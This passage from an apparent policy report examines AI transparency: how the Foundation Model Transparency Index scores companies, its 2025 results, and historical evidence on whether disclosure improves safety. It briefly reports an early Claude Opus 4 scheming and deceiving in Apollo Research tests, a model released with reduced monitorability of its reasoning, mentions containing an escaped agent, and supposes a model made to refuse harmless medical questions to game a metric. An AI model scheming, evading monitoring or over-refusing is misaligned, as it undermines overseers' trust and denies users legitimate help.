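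To build the evaluation capacity that the Carnegie report calls for, California would also have to find enough qualified people without close ties to the companies. Since working on the report, one member of its writing group has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is, though they don't discredit the report, and the state needs officials with technical experience. A long waiting period between jobs would make the field even smaller.

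As an easier first step, California could ask the six companies in the White House accord for their auditors' full reports. SB 53 doesn't require the companies to share these, but officials could reasonably begin their own inquiries with any company that refused.

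## Measuring transparency and testing whether it improves safety

To learn whether companies in general are becoming more open, researchers have to ask many companies the same questions and count the answers, rather than check one company's disclosure. They also have to count illnesses, errors or attacks to learn whether openness makes anyone safer, but few researchers have done this for AI.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies

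The best-known count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT runs. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe its third edition. Each company chooses its flagship model in consultation with the team, which scores the company on 100 indicators. These are yes-or-no questions worth one point each. They fall into three domains:

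- **Upstream** (34 indicators) covers what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and money.
- **Model** (30 indicators) covers the model's properties, abilities, risks, safeguards and release.
- **Downstream** (36 indicators) covers who uses the model and for what, how the company monitors it after release, and its rules for users.

In 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write reports answering all 100 questions. Seven agreed. The team wrote reports for six others from public documents, using an AI agent to find material that people had missed. Two team members then independently scored each of the 13 reports on every question. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

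Each company received its draft scores and had a week to respond. It could point out a document the scorers had overlooked or earn a point by publishing missing information. These exchanges raised the average score by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

A score therefore partly measures how much staff time a company spends on the Index. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Some of that gap probably reflects secrecy, since a company that declines to write a report may be less open in general. But some facts, such as how many employees work on each part of a model, are hard for an outsider to find even if the company would share them.

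### Scoring an invented disclosure

One indicator concerns the time required to build the model. The scoring rules printed in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* require a developer to disclose the number of weeks, days or hours, the total hours of chip use, and the type of chip. A developer that writes only "Training the model took three weeks" gets no point. Under the 2023 and 2024 rules, copied in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*, the number of weeks was enough.

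| What the developer writes | Training time, 2024 rules | Training time, 2025 rules | Hardware, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Training the model took three weeks." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Training the model took three weeks and 1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Training the model took three weeks and 1 million hours on 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips." | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stricter rule produces more useful information, since "three weeks" alone could describe a model of almost any size. IBM reported that each of its H100 chips performed about 6.8 × 10^17 operations an hour, so 1 million chip-hours comes to roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. That probably puts the model above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and far below the one for systemic risk.

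### The 2025 results

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
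| **Average of all companies scored that year** | **37** | **58** | **41** |

One passage in the 2025 paper also gives scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but the paper's published average of 40.69 matches only the scores in its table.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and earned an average of 15% of the available points in that area. They averaged 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact.

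The results on safety testing are also poor. Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards work, and none released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how far the published scores reflect memorised answers.

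Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies withhold results on risk because these could help people who want to sue. Companies have more reason to publish good test scores, which help sell the product. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and asks harder questions.

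The companies' own reasons vary in quality. Google argued that exact computing figures, combined with other facts, could help competitors reconstruct its methods. Anthropic covered 27 indicators with one general sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property.

### How much of the fall is real

Much of the drop in the Index's average score, from 58 to 41, comes from a change in which companies the team scored. Four companies entered the Index for the first time in 2025 and averaged under 22 points. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from 55 to 49. For the seven of those nine that wrote their own reports both times, it fell only from 56 to 54.

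Even these smaller differences are hard to interpret because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team derived the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. A company could therefore lose points while still disclosing everything it had before. The averages also obscure large changes for individual companies, such as IBM's gain of 31 points and Mistral's loss of 37.

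Facts that companies have stopped publishing are better evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Neither disclosed the equivalent in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to submit transparency reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the team contacted in 2024 agreed to do so, compared with 30% in 2025.

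No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In October, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 results as the latest. Those results cover models that companies chose in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models or California's SB 53 applied. They can't show whether either law has worked, but they provide a baseline for later comparison.

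Other studies rank the same companies differently because they measure different things. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores nine companies on how well they disclose changes to models after release. The average score was 44% of the maximum. OpenAI came first, though it was seventh in the Index, and Meta came last. But two of Meta's models were among the eight that tied for third place in *MÖVE*, the German benchmark, which scores 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act. A buyer should therefore check the scores on the questions that matter for the purchase and ignore the total.

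### Why a high score doesn't show that a product is safe

The Index gives companies points for disclosing facts, whether good or bad. Under the 2023 and 2024 rules, a company could earn a point for labour protections by reporting that it did not protect the people who label its data. Under the 2025 rules, a company can earn a point by disclosing that it doesn't know how those people are paid or treated. Rewarding such admissions makes sense in a measure of openness, because they are informative, but would make no sense in a safety rating.

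The indicators also all count equally, so a chart of how the company organises its staff adds as much to its score as the results of its risk tests. Only ten indicators directly concern the model's risks and the safeguards trained into it, so a company could disclose nothing about either and still score 90.

IBM earned its 95 points for a small model. It estimates that training the 8-billion-weight version of Granite 3.0 took 5.66 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power revealed the least about it. IBM showed that a company can answer nearly every question, but it had less to lose by answering than a developer at the frontier.

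In October 2023, Lambert attacked the first edition of the Index in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, though he later reviewed the indicators for the 2025 edition. The Stanford centre that houses the Index has partnerships with IBM and Google, a potential conflict of interest. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnerships and say they did not affect the scores.

An index of safety practices is closer to what readers worried about AI safety want. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gave no company more than a C+ in its latest review. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. Outsiders could notice this because the companies had published the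 commitments, but publishing them did not prevent the change.

### The cycle that disclosure depends on

Fung, Graham and Weil explain in *Full Disclosure* why publishing information sometimes changes conduct. They describe a cycle with four steps:

1. An organisation discloses a fact that people can find and understand.
2. People use it to make different choices.
3. The organisation notices that their choices have changed and works out why.
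4. It improves its product or practices in order to win those people back.

If any step fails, the organisation has little reason to improve. The cycle works best when people get the information as they are deciding, in a form that fits how they already make decisions. In the California report's historical cases, smokers saw the tobacco warning at the right moment, but it contained too little information to change many choices. The energy companies emphasised uncertainty, which made the science harder to act on.

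Researchers can also test the cycle by measuring separately whether people saw the information, whether they chose differently, whether the organisation changed, and whether fewer people were harmed.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100. Customers could see the grade at the door and go elsewhere.

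Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, revenue and hospital admissions before and after Los Angeles introduced restaurant hygiene grades. Inspection scores rose. Revenue increased by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Since illness might have fallen everywhere for other reasons, they compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and concluded that the grades had cut admissions for food poisoning by 20%. For years this was perhaps the most popular evidence that disclosure can protect people.

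In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the health result using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high at the start and would have fallen anyway. When they applied the same method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

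This removes the support for the 20% fall in illness but does not affect the evidence on revenue and inspection scores. The higher scores, however, may partly reflect inspectors' reluctance to give a restaurant 89 when 90 earns an A. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) had already reported that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. Apparently, the first three steps of the cycle can work, and the organisation can improve its score, without a measurable gain in safety.

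Ho now sits on the Transparency Index's advisory board and co-wrote the California report, so at least some advocates of AI transparency know this history well.

### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. New York's death rate, adjusted for how sick the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Supporters credited the published rates for the decline.

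But a surgeon can also lower their death rate by avoiding risky patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, of whom 2 die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom another 2 die. The death rate is 4%. If the surgeon turns away the very sick patients, it falls to 2.5%, although the surgeon is no more skilful. The states adjusted their figures to prevent this, but a surgeon examining a patient can see signs of danger that don't appear in the records.

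Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* They used records of elderly heart patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere. After the report cards, the patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were healthier than those who had it before. By one measure, they had needed roughly 4 to 5 percent less hospital care in the year before surgery. Sicker patients had worse outcomes and cost more to treat than before the report cards. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

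Surveys by Schneider and Epstein support this account. In 1996 they reported that 63% of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Two years later they reported that only 12% of 474 bypass patients had known about the state's guide before their operation. So surgeons reacted to the guide even though most patients never used it.

The long-term effect could be better if weaker surgeons improve or stop operating. Still, AI disclosure rules could create a similar problem. A developer required to publish how often its model answers dangerous requests could lower that figure by making the model refuse harmless medical questions as well. A regulator would need to require developers to publish how often their models refuse harmless requests too.

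### Pollution and drinking water

In 1986, two years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress required American factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The government published the first figures in 1989 as the Toxics Release Inventory. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

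Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. It is hard to know how much of this drop disclosure caused, because the inventory took effect nationwide all at once and Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990. The reports were also factories' own estimates. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared them with air monitor readings and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the air.

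Reporting thresholds also distorted the totals, because a factory that used slightly less of a chemical than the limit could stop reporting its releases. Bennear (2008) calculated that this might explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in releases in Massachusetts. The computing thresholds in AI law could cause a similar distortion if developers keep models just below them.

The evidence from drinking water is clearer. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to tell their customers each year about contaminants and violations, and larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The mailing requirement reduced total violations at the larger suppliers by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

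Households can't usually change their water supplier, so lost customers don't explain the improvement. Managers may have feared complaints to local politicians, or may have paid more attention to a problem they would have to describe in writing. This suggests that disclosure could also help people such as loan applicants, who don't choose the AI system that affects them. But a water supplier has to meet legal limits on contaminants, and anyone can see from its report when it has broken them. Most AI disclosures can't be checked against a comparable limit.

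### AI disclosures that led to changes

The clearest AI example is software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 faces. The products were almost always right about light-skinned men but made many mistakes about dark-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies that the first study had not named.

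| Company | Error rate for dark-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies exposed by the first study did better in the second test than Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered. This suggests that publicity caused at least part of the improvement, though nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first test. The three companies might also have tuned their products to a set of faces they knew about. And a more accurate product isn't necessarily safer if the police use it to watch a crowd.

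Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program, made by the software company Epic, that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At their own hospital, the program missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Its overall accuracy was well below what Epic had reported. Epic revised the program the following year and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

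Outside scrutiny has also delayed a product. In 2024 Microsoft planned to launch Recall, an AI feature that regularly saves screenshots. Security researchers examined an early version and showed that an intruder could easily read the saved data. Microsoft postponed the launch, encrypted the data and turned the feature off by default.

Some changes happen before the public hears of a problem. In 2025, Anthropic let the evaluation organisation Apollo Research test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived so often that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further before release and published Apollo's advice in the system card. Apollo's early access was the useful disclosure here, because Anthropic could still change the model.

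New rules are harder to trace to a disclosure, because legislators act for many reasons. Wan and colleagues say that policymakers drew on the 2023 Transparency Index for the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, though the team behind the index has an interest in showing its influence. OpenAI gave its account of the Hugging Face break-in before it asked for a tougher SB 53. A missing document can also prompt questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that British lawmakers challenged Google for being late with Gemini 2.5 documents that it had publicly committed to release.

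### AI disclosures that changed little

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of any automated tool that largely replaces human judgement in hiring. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

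Transparency can also fail to improve safety when the disclosure is clear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting a substantial fall in how well people could monitor its reasoning. Customers mostly buy a model for what it can do, and those who worried about monitoring had no obvious way to make OpenAI fix the problem.

When a company changed its product, outsiders had usually measured a specific fault that the company could repair in months. The company also had customers who cared about the fault, or a reputation to protect. Companies' documents about themselves less often report such a fault, and the fall in monitorability may have no quick repair. However, these are only a few well-known cases, and people remember disclosures that caused a scandal better than ones nobody read. A fair test would start with a list of disclosures and track what happened after each one.

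### How researchers could test AI disclosure

A study of ordinary products could measure every step of the cycle. Researchers could offer triage software to a group of hospitals and randomly choose which get the vague description of its errors and which get the detailed table by age group. They could record whether managers read the document, whether they avoided using the software for children, and how many urgent patients waited too long. A year later, they could check whether the vendor had reduced the error rate for children.

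The study would have to be fairly large. If 6% of urgent patients wait too long with the vague description and 5% with the detailed one, researchers would need about 8,300 urgent patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital that sees 3,000 urgent patients a year would take almost three years to reach that number, so each group would need several hospitals, and more still because patients at the same hospital tend to get similar treatment.

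The state laws on frontier developers are much harder to test. A developer uses the same safety framework everywhere, so researchers can't compare California with a state that has no such law. Catastrophes are also too rare for their frequency to show a law's effect. Even if disclosure halved the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90% to 95%, so such a decade would be almost no evidence of whether the law had worked.

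Researchers would have to use earlier signs instead, such as how long a developer takes to contain an escaped agent, how many faults outside testers find and the developer fixes, or how often it delays a release after a bad result. The frontier laws could help by requiring developers to report these figures in the same form every year. Even then, as with the restaurant grades, companies may improve on a measure they know about without reducing harm.

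### Seeing without controlling

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford dispute the belief behind much of this work, that people who can see inside a system can hold it to account. They describe ten limits of transparency. The most important for AI safety is that disclosing information doesn't give people power they lack. If a company can't be shamed, sued or abandoned by its customers, it can reveal a harmful practice and continue it. People who see this happen may become cynical and stop looking.

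Ananny and Crawford add that openness can mislead. A company can bury an important fact in thousands of pages, and people can look at code or weights without understanding them. Systems also change, so an accurate description may soon be out of date. Transparency can also shift responsibility to the public, though many loan applicants, for example, lack the time or training to investigate a bank's software. They would rather examine how a system works in use, including the people who build it, run it and profit from it, than rely on the code for answers.

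Much of this fits the evidence. Almost nobody used Pennsylvania's guide to choose a surgeon, and four AI companies weakened their promises despite a published commitment.

Defenders of disclosure, such as Bommasani and colleagues, can reply that they don't expect disclosure to work alone. Control also depends on information. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but it has to learn about the danger first. Disclosure can sometimes benefit people without direct control too, as the Massachusetts water suppliers improved even though their customers couldn't switch to another supplier.

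The reply is strongest where someone already has the power to act but lacks information. It is weaker for American laws that require a developer to describe a risk but let the developer decide how to respond. When OpenAI disclosed the fall in monitorability, California could have checked whether the company was following its own framework, but SB 53 gave the state no power to delay the model on the grounds that it was too risky. The EU's AI Office could use the same disclosure to start an investigation that might end with the Commission restricting the model.
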